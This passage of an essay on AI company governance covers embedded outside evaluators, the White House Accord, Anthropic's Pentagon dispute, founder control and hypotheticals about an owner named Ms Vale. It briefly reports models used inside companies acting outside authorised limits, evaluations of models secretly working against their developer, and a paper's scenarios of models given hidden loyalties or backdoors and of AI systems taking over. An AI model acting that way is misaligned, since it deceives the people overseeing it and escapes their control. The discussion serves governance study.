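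Staff may also oppose caution. Most employees at an AI company don't work on safety, and many own shares that would lose value if a flagship model were months late. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, roughly half as many as had signed the letter supporting Altman, although the company had since grown to several thousand people. If a board holds back a profitable model, most of its staff may therefore oppose the decision.

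## Outside evaluators and auditors inside the company

Outside evaluators don't work for the company's owner, and they needn't own shares that lose value when a model is late. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. By December, Anthropic had given this access to a small team, and OpenAI had begun a narrower pilot. No public document gives any of these evaluators the power to stop a model.

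### The September promises

In an essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These are outside testers who work alongside the company's own staff. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman later made the same pledge for OpenAI, on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

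Until then, outside testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Someone inside OpenAI might have had a better chance of catching it. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, as the New York Times reported, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in and the company had ignored them.

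Outsiders without access depend on what the company chooses to tell them. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about security incidents involving its own models. In a follow-up letter, he complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested or addressed how often models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

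### METR's work at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR. The six team members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

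Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for choosing evaluators, who should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has long relied on donations and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Accenture is a less obvious fit because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

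Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

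A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR questioned Anthropic's reading of its own safety rules within three weeks of the announcement, which is good evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic publicly, although it could not make Anthropic change its decision.

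Gyges argues that METR isn't a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. These are strong reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its reports still have some value, since it published a finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike.

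### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations as its first embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined subject:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models might secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. It has six people there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
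- Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its staff will be on site for six weeks (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, because OpenAI has agreed in advance what each team may examine. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Other safety researchers told NPR that the programme was far weaker than the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

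OpenAI's publication terms are stricter than Anthropic's in one important respect. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee told Apollo that an executive had overruled a warning, Apollo would have to find a document that showed this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

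In September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it works badly for an owner's edit. If an evaluator at Harrow found Ms Vale's overnight edit and had to wait 30 days to publish, the chatbot could have another 1.8 million conversations about drug doses during the wait.

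If an executive ordered a change to the public ChatGPT's system prompt, OpenAI's assessors might never find it. The announced scope of their work covers training, internal tests and internal use, but not that system prompt or orders to change it.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems, arrange outside assessments, and have an independent board committee review progress.

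The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety monitoring team of its own staff | End of December 2026 |
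| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the Accord | End of January 2027 |

The companies have a month between hiring an auditor and having the minimum standards in place, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The wording on boards is also weaker than the rest. A company "will aim to" hold the committee meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

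All of this is voluntary. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Vellante (2026) notes in *The AI control gap* that the Accord creates no public authority with guaranteed access or power to punish a company that fails to comply. A company that secretly skipped a promised audit might face a lawsuit for misleading investors, but one that openly withdrew would be harder to challenge.

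The Accord therefore doesn't bind an owner who disagrees with it. If SpaceX's auditor objected to a new version of Grok, Elon Musk could release it anyway, and he could replace the directors on the committee that reviewed his decision. He would have to consider how the US government, one of SpaceX's largest customers, would react. But the controls described in December are meant to stop models from entering systems "in unexpected ways", and an order to make Grok praise Musk would not obviously break them.

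### Evaluators, auditors and bank supervisors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. They do similar work, but bank supervisors have much more power. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks and pays for its work mainly through mandatory fees on banks. An examiner who finds a problem can tell the bank to fix it. If the bank doesn't, the agency can issue a formal order, impose fines, remove managers and, as a last resort, close the bank.

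An auditor has the narrower job of comparing a company's conduct or accounts with a standard and giving an opinion. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A financial auditor still has some leverage, because listed companies must publish audited accounts and investors take it seriously when an auditor refuses to approve them. The Accord attaches no comparable consequence to a bad safety audit.

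| | Embedded evaluator | Auditor | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | It has agreed to | It has hired them, sometimes because the law requires an audit | The law requires it |
| Who pays | Depends on the evaluator | The company | Often banks, through compulsory fees |
| What they produce | Findings about risk | An opinion on whether the company met a standard | Findings and orders to correct problems |
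| What they can do if the company refuses to act | Publish what the agreement allows, or leave | Give a bad opinion or resign | Fine the bank, remove managers or close it |

The comparison with banks is more encouraging when applied to how evaluators might develop. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding by law only later. Anthropic and OpenAI may be creating the offices, security rules and working habits that a future regulator would need. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

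### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

Meta has tried giving outsiders a small amount of binding power through its Oversight Board. Suzanne Nossel, who joined the board in 2021, draws lessons for AI from it in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Just Security, September 2026). The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing.

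The Oversight Board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta funds the board through a trust that the company can't simply take back, and has promised to carry out the board's decisions unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta may reject them.

In 2021, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company's rules did not allow an indefinite one. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook set the suspension at two years. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the policy.

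An owner may therefore accept binding decisions on single cases while keeping control of the rules. An AI company could let an outside panel restore a deleted safeguard while keeping the right to rewrite every other part of the prompt. Such a panel would have helped with Ms Vale's edit if someone had brought it the case that night. It would have needed secure funding and fast access to the evidence, and Ms Vale would have had to agree to it before she wanted to make the edit.

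### The planned industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to test advanced models before release. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

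The companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. By contrast, a federal agency oversees FINRA, which can fine or expel brokers. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers to belong. An AI company expelled from a purely private body could keep selling its models.

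A shared standard would still help, because auditors need something to audit against and the companies' own frameworks differ widely. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would also require companies to fix the problems that testers find.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

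*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| | Main backer or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
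| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would be the strictest on releases because a company could not release a model until the regulator approved it. If the regulator could only block releases, a model would go out unless the regulator acted in time. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September, when the proposal at the time would have required companies to embed outside evaluators.

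President Trump opposes federal legislation, so a bill would probably become law only if he changed his mind or Congress overrode his veto. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws such as California's SB 53.

### Capture, delay and political misuse

Opponents of such a power can argue that AI companies would capture the regulator, so that officials would protect the industry they supervise. The risk is real because many people qualified to judge advanced models have worked for the companies that build them or may hope to. In banking, a US law partly addresses this problem by barring senior examiners for one year from joining a bank they recently supervised. OpenAI's terms for its assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A captured regulator might give the public false confidence, but the owner would have no more formal power over releases than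 today.

Regulators can also be slow. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. That delay favoured the bank, but slow approval of AI models would mostly hurt the developers, and perhaps people who would benefit from a safer new version. A law could give the regulator 30 days to decide and require written reasons for any extension. But if a release went ahead automatically after 30 days, a company might supply evidence late so that the deadline passed before the regulator could decide.

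Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. A president who could block models might demand that they give friendlier answers about his policies in return for approval. The proposed regulator would be in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. An owner with influence in Washington might also encourage the regulator to hold back a competitor's model. A president's influence over every company could end up replacing an owner's control over one chatbot.

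Congress could reduce this risk by letting the regulator block models only for specified dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and by allowing quick appeals to a court. It could also require the regulator to rely on published findings from evaluators whom neither the company nor the president can dismiss. A company could still quietly change its chatbot's answers to avoid a dispute, but a regulator that wanted to block a model for its politics would have to find a safety reason that evaluators and a judge would accept.

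## The arguments for and against concentrated control

A president could misuse the power to block models, and investors could misuse the power to replace directors who delay one. A founder whom neither can easily remove may therefore look like the safest person to put in charge. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Investors lose money when a company delays a model, so they push for speed.
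2. A founder with secure votes can refuse them.
3. The founder understands the company's purpose, and cares about it, more than investors do.
4. One person can decide faster than a committee and can't hide behind it.

### Investors, competitors and the founder's vision

*Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that hedge funds earn much of their income from a share of their own investors' returns. They may therefore want a company to take more risk than is good for its other shareholders.

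But secure votes protect a founder only from shareholders. Anthropic's founders have such votes, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as describing a business under heavy pressure from competitors. Anthropic won't slow down alone, and it expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI.

The law professors Goshen and Hamdani defend founders' judgement in more detail in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that founders value control because it lets them pursue a vision, meaning any business strategy that the founder believes will earn more than the market rate. Investors may be unable to judge that strategy until it has succeeded or failed. Goshen and Hamdani are challenging the usual picture of a controlling shareholder as someone out to gain at the other shareholders' expense.

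Suppose Ms Vale owns 10% of Harrow and believes that six more months of testing would win hospitals as customers. Investors doubt it, and if they could dismiss her after one bad quarter, nobody would find out who was right. If she has enough votes to continue testing and her plan works, the other shareholders receive 90% of the gain. Goshen and Hamdani therefore want the law to protect the founder's control as well as the minority shareholders' money.

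Their defence covers less than the founder of an AI company might want. A founder who gives up profit to avoid harming the public isn't pursuing a vision in their sense, unless she thinks caution will be profitable. And users harmed by her strategy bear a loss even though they had no claim on the profits.

Share prices give the argument some support. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not be the cause, since the founders of the most sought-after companies are best placed to insist on it. Three years is also too short to test what happens when a founder keeps control for decades.

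Anthropic justifies its founder share by saying that the founders are especially suited to look after its mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, citing Bloomberg, gives the more general reason that such shares protect founders from shareholder pressure. Anthropic warns in its filing that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a general vote.

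The claim about accountability is weaker. The public can easily blame one person, but that changes little if nobody can remove him. An owner can also blame his staff. When xAI blamed an employee for the instruction that shielded Elon Musk from criticism in Grok's answers, outsiders could not check whether this was true.

Groups can fail too. A paper discussed by Fortune argues that OpenAI's directors damaged the mission they were meant to protect when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. They thought he couldn't be trusted to lead a safe company, but he returned, and the directors who cared most about safety left.

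### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

A dispute over military uses of Claude tested the argument for founders in practice. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

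The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

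Amodei appears to have led the decision. He negotiated by email with an under secretary, attended the meeting with Hegseth and issued the refusal on Anthropic's behalf. The court's account of the facts includes no board vote.

The refusal put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk, but the larger danger was losing other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. The company feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. By September it said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its losses in court, and it could evidently survive them, since Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on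 hand when it filed to go public in October.

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts reviewed his decision. The details of the appeals ruling come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
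| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk | No, the government had no real basis for expecting sabotage | Yes, under a broader law that does not require a bad motive |

The judges also differed on how much control Anthropic has over a model after delivery. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. The appeals court's majority considered future versions of Claude, which the Pentagon would need and which Anthropic would shape through training. The majority assumed that the company had "noble intentions" but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

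Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion and was never meant for a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's record of reversing panels that sided with the executive makes a rehearing likely, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

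### Would a board have refused too?

When Anthropic refused to give up its two restrictions in February, Amodei relied on his position as chief executive, and the board could have overruled him. The founders' special votes played no part, because the company planned to issue the share carrying those votes immediately before its stock market listing, months after the refusal.

A board might well have made the same choice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could legally put its purpose ahead of some profit. The company said that giving up the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Directors who believed this would have had good reason to refuse, and they could have met within three days.

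The directors might also have followed Amodei regardless of their own views. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that chief executives seen as uniquely valuable have great power over boards, even without formal control. If Amodei had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, they might have let him.

An ordinary company's board, with billions of dollars at stake and no stated purpose beyond profit, would probably have been more tempted to sign. OpenAI, whose board is appointed by a nonprofit, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". But the comparison is loose because OpenAI's directors did not face the same ultimatum.

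The refusal depended on what Amodei believed, and a founder who agreed with Hegseth could have dropped both restrictions just as quickly. Keeping one promise is also weak evidence that a company will keep another, since Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training in the same month.

The policy had limited force because it was only a contract term, and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The refusal denied the Pentagon Claude for the two uses, but the Pentagon could still try them with another company's model. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

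Hegseth also objected that "unelected tech executives" should not determine what the armed forces do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on that supplier. Anthropic's best reply is that it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which suggests it was not trying to control military operations.

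Critics on the other side also object that executives lack a public mandate. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) writes of deciding how much harm the world should accept from AI: "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice."

### Why one person's control is risky

A person with sole control of an AI model can be wrong, change their mind or serve their own interests. The same is true of people who run other kinds of companies, but a chatbot repeats its controller's choice in millions of conversations.

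Suppose that any decision about how a chatbot should discuss drug doses has a 5% chance of being wrong. If 100 companies with 400,000 users each decide independently, about five will get it wrong, which affects 2 million people. Those people can compare their answers with the ones their friends get from other chatbots. If Ms Vale decides for all 40 million of Harrow's users, the average number affected is still 2 million, but there is a 5% chance that everyone gets bad advice at once, with no correct version to compare it with. But she can correct the mistake for everyone within minutes, if she notices it and wants to.

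The problem with concentrated control grows over time. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that lasting founder control carries substantial costs and risks, even if it made sense when the company went public. A founder who understood the first chatbots may not understand later models well. She may also sell most of her shares while keeping voting control, and would then lose little money from a bad decision.

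Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder extend them. Goshen and Hamdani would be warier of a deadline, since a founder's vision may take longer to carry out. Anthropic's arrangement lets its founders end their special vote after ten years, which leaves the decision to the founders, whose own judgement is in question.

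Investors might welcome such a deadline for reasons unrelated to safety. If Harrow's founder had been holding back a profitable but dangerous model, the deadline would give the decision to shareholders who wanted to sell the model. Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal protects investors from a bad founder, but the public still needs separate protection.

### Models loyal to one person

The most serious worry about concentrated control is that someone could use AI to take over a country. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power illegally has historically needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems come to do much of this work, a leader will need fewer people to agree. Whoever decides how those systems behave could then have the kind of power that once required an army's cooperation.

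The paper describes three dangers. A head of state or company could have AI systems built to obey him openly, even when his orders break the law. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Or someone could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it serves its users normally but puts one person's interests first when the stakes are high. Governments and companies might adopt such a model widely without knowing about the loyalty, and the model might pass it on to any later models it helped to build.

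A secret loyalty is meant to go unnoticed until it is too late, unlike the overnight edit at Harrow. It also differs from Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, which users could see.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies and governments adopt rules against AI helping anyone seize power, and build systems that follow these rules whoever gives the order. They also recommend that independent experts inspect models and their training for hidden loyalties, and that security inside a company prevent even senior executives from secretly altering a model. They say several independent groups should have access to the strongest systems and know what those systems can do, and governments should avoid relying on a single supplier for military AI.

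In a memo, the Pentagon's under secretary raised a related fear about Anthropic, that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The district court found very little evidence for this, and noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before use. By Davidson and colleagues' reasoning, such tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty, but that risk would be a reason to inspect every supplier's models closely, including those of companies that accept the Pentagon's terms.

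Sceptics can object that the argument needs several things to go wrong together. Armed forces would have to rely heavily on AI, inspections would have to fail, and engineers would have to keep quiet. Precise and hidden control also looks difficult, since xAI's edits to Grok's prompt moved some of its political answers to the left. This is reassuring about today's methods but less so about later ones, because companies are trying hard to make models follow instructions more reliably, and AI systems can take over work from engineers who might have objected.

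Another objection is that a model which obeys one person is still under human control. If the alternative is an AI system seizing power, a human takeover might be the lesser danger. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* doubts that there is such a neat trade-off between the two dangers. Someone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with great power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. The attempt could therefore make it much easier for an AI system with its own aims to take over.

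### Three cases at Harrow

First, suppose Ms Vale is careful and Harrow's board is reckless. The directors want to release a model on Monday because investors are impatient. Ms Vale has seen tests suggesting that it could help people make poisons. If she has enough votes, she can replace the directors and stop the release. If she doesn't, the directors can dismiss her and release the model. In this case, the public is safer if she has control.

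However, a permanent right to block releases would have been enough for her to stop this one. She did not need the power to order a release or rewrite the chatbot's answers. Super-voting shares give a founder all of these powers, but the argument that founders resist pressure to move quickly supports only the right to block releases.

Now suppose the owner is careless and faces a careful committee. Out of every 100 models, ten are dangerous. Ms Vale approves all the safe ones and half of the dangerous ones, so five dangerous models reach the public when she decides alone. The committee catches nine dangerous models in ten but also holds back a fifth of the safe ones. If a release needs the approval of both, and they make their mistakes independently, the number of dangerous releases falls to

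10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Requiring both approvals prevents 4.5 dangerous releases but needlessly delays 18 of the 90 safe models, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release is more than four times as bad as a delay. That is surely true of a model that could help people make poisons, but the committee would do more harm than good if the problem were only that a model sometimes gives dull restaurant advice.

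The benefit also disappears if Ms Vale can replace the committee's members, because they may learn to approve whatever she approves. The number of dangerous releases would then return to five, and the public might feel safer because a committee had approved the releases.

Requiring both approvals would also have worked in the first case, since Ms Vale could have withheld hers. But it would delay urgent repairs, so either side should be able to withdraw a dangerous model or restore a deleted safeguard without waiting for the other.

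In the last case, Ms Vale, the owner of Harrow, has run it carefully for fifteen years, and nobody has felt the need for a committee that could overrule her. She dies and leaves her shares to a son who is running for governor and wants the chatbot to praise him. Her good judgement protected users only while she was in charge, and the staff have no practice in refusing an order.

Whether the son gains control depends on Harrow's charter. Some companies, including SpaceX, let special votes pass to family members. A sale of the whole company could be just as dangerous. Goshen and Hamdani say a controlling owner has the right to sell control at a premium, and the highest bidder might be someone who particularly wants to influence what 40 million people read.

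Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure better than most founder-led companies. The founders' special share lapses if too few of them remain, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps the right to elect most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then. But he thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than one built for AI safety, so its trustees might be better at dealing with a dishonest successor than with a dangerous model.

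### Committees with views of their own

A committee can also impose its opinions on users. Harrow's committee might forbid the chatbot to discuss drug doses at all, which would protect some people but leave others, who can't afford a doctor, without help. The committee might make the chatbot refuse too much because its members would be blamed if someone died after following the chatbot's advice, but few people would blame them for an answer that a patient never received.

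In an interview quoted by Austin, Altman said people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for the freedom to make their own choices. An owner who thinks this way may leave adults freer than a cautious committee would. But an owner can also impose opinions, as Musk did with his changes to Grok, and users can't vote out either an owner or a committee.

Public opinion gives the committee some support. A poll cited by Austin found that 86% of Americans would back independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But people who support safety standards in general may not agree with every refusal. Someone who wants strict rules on weapons, for example, may want none on political satire.

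Publishing the rules for model behaviour partly answers the objection. If Harrow published its rule on drug doses, doctors could point out that it was too strict, journalists could test whether the chatbot followed it, and users who disliked it could choose another company's chatbot. A committee that could enforce only published rules would also have less room to add its own preferences case by case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already allows some of this scrutiny.

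Austin wants AI governance to be representative and accountable as well as transparent, but publishing a model's rules provides only transparency. OpenAI's employees write the *Model Spec* and approve its final text. Users can read its rules and complain about them, but have no vote on whether a rule stays.
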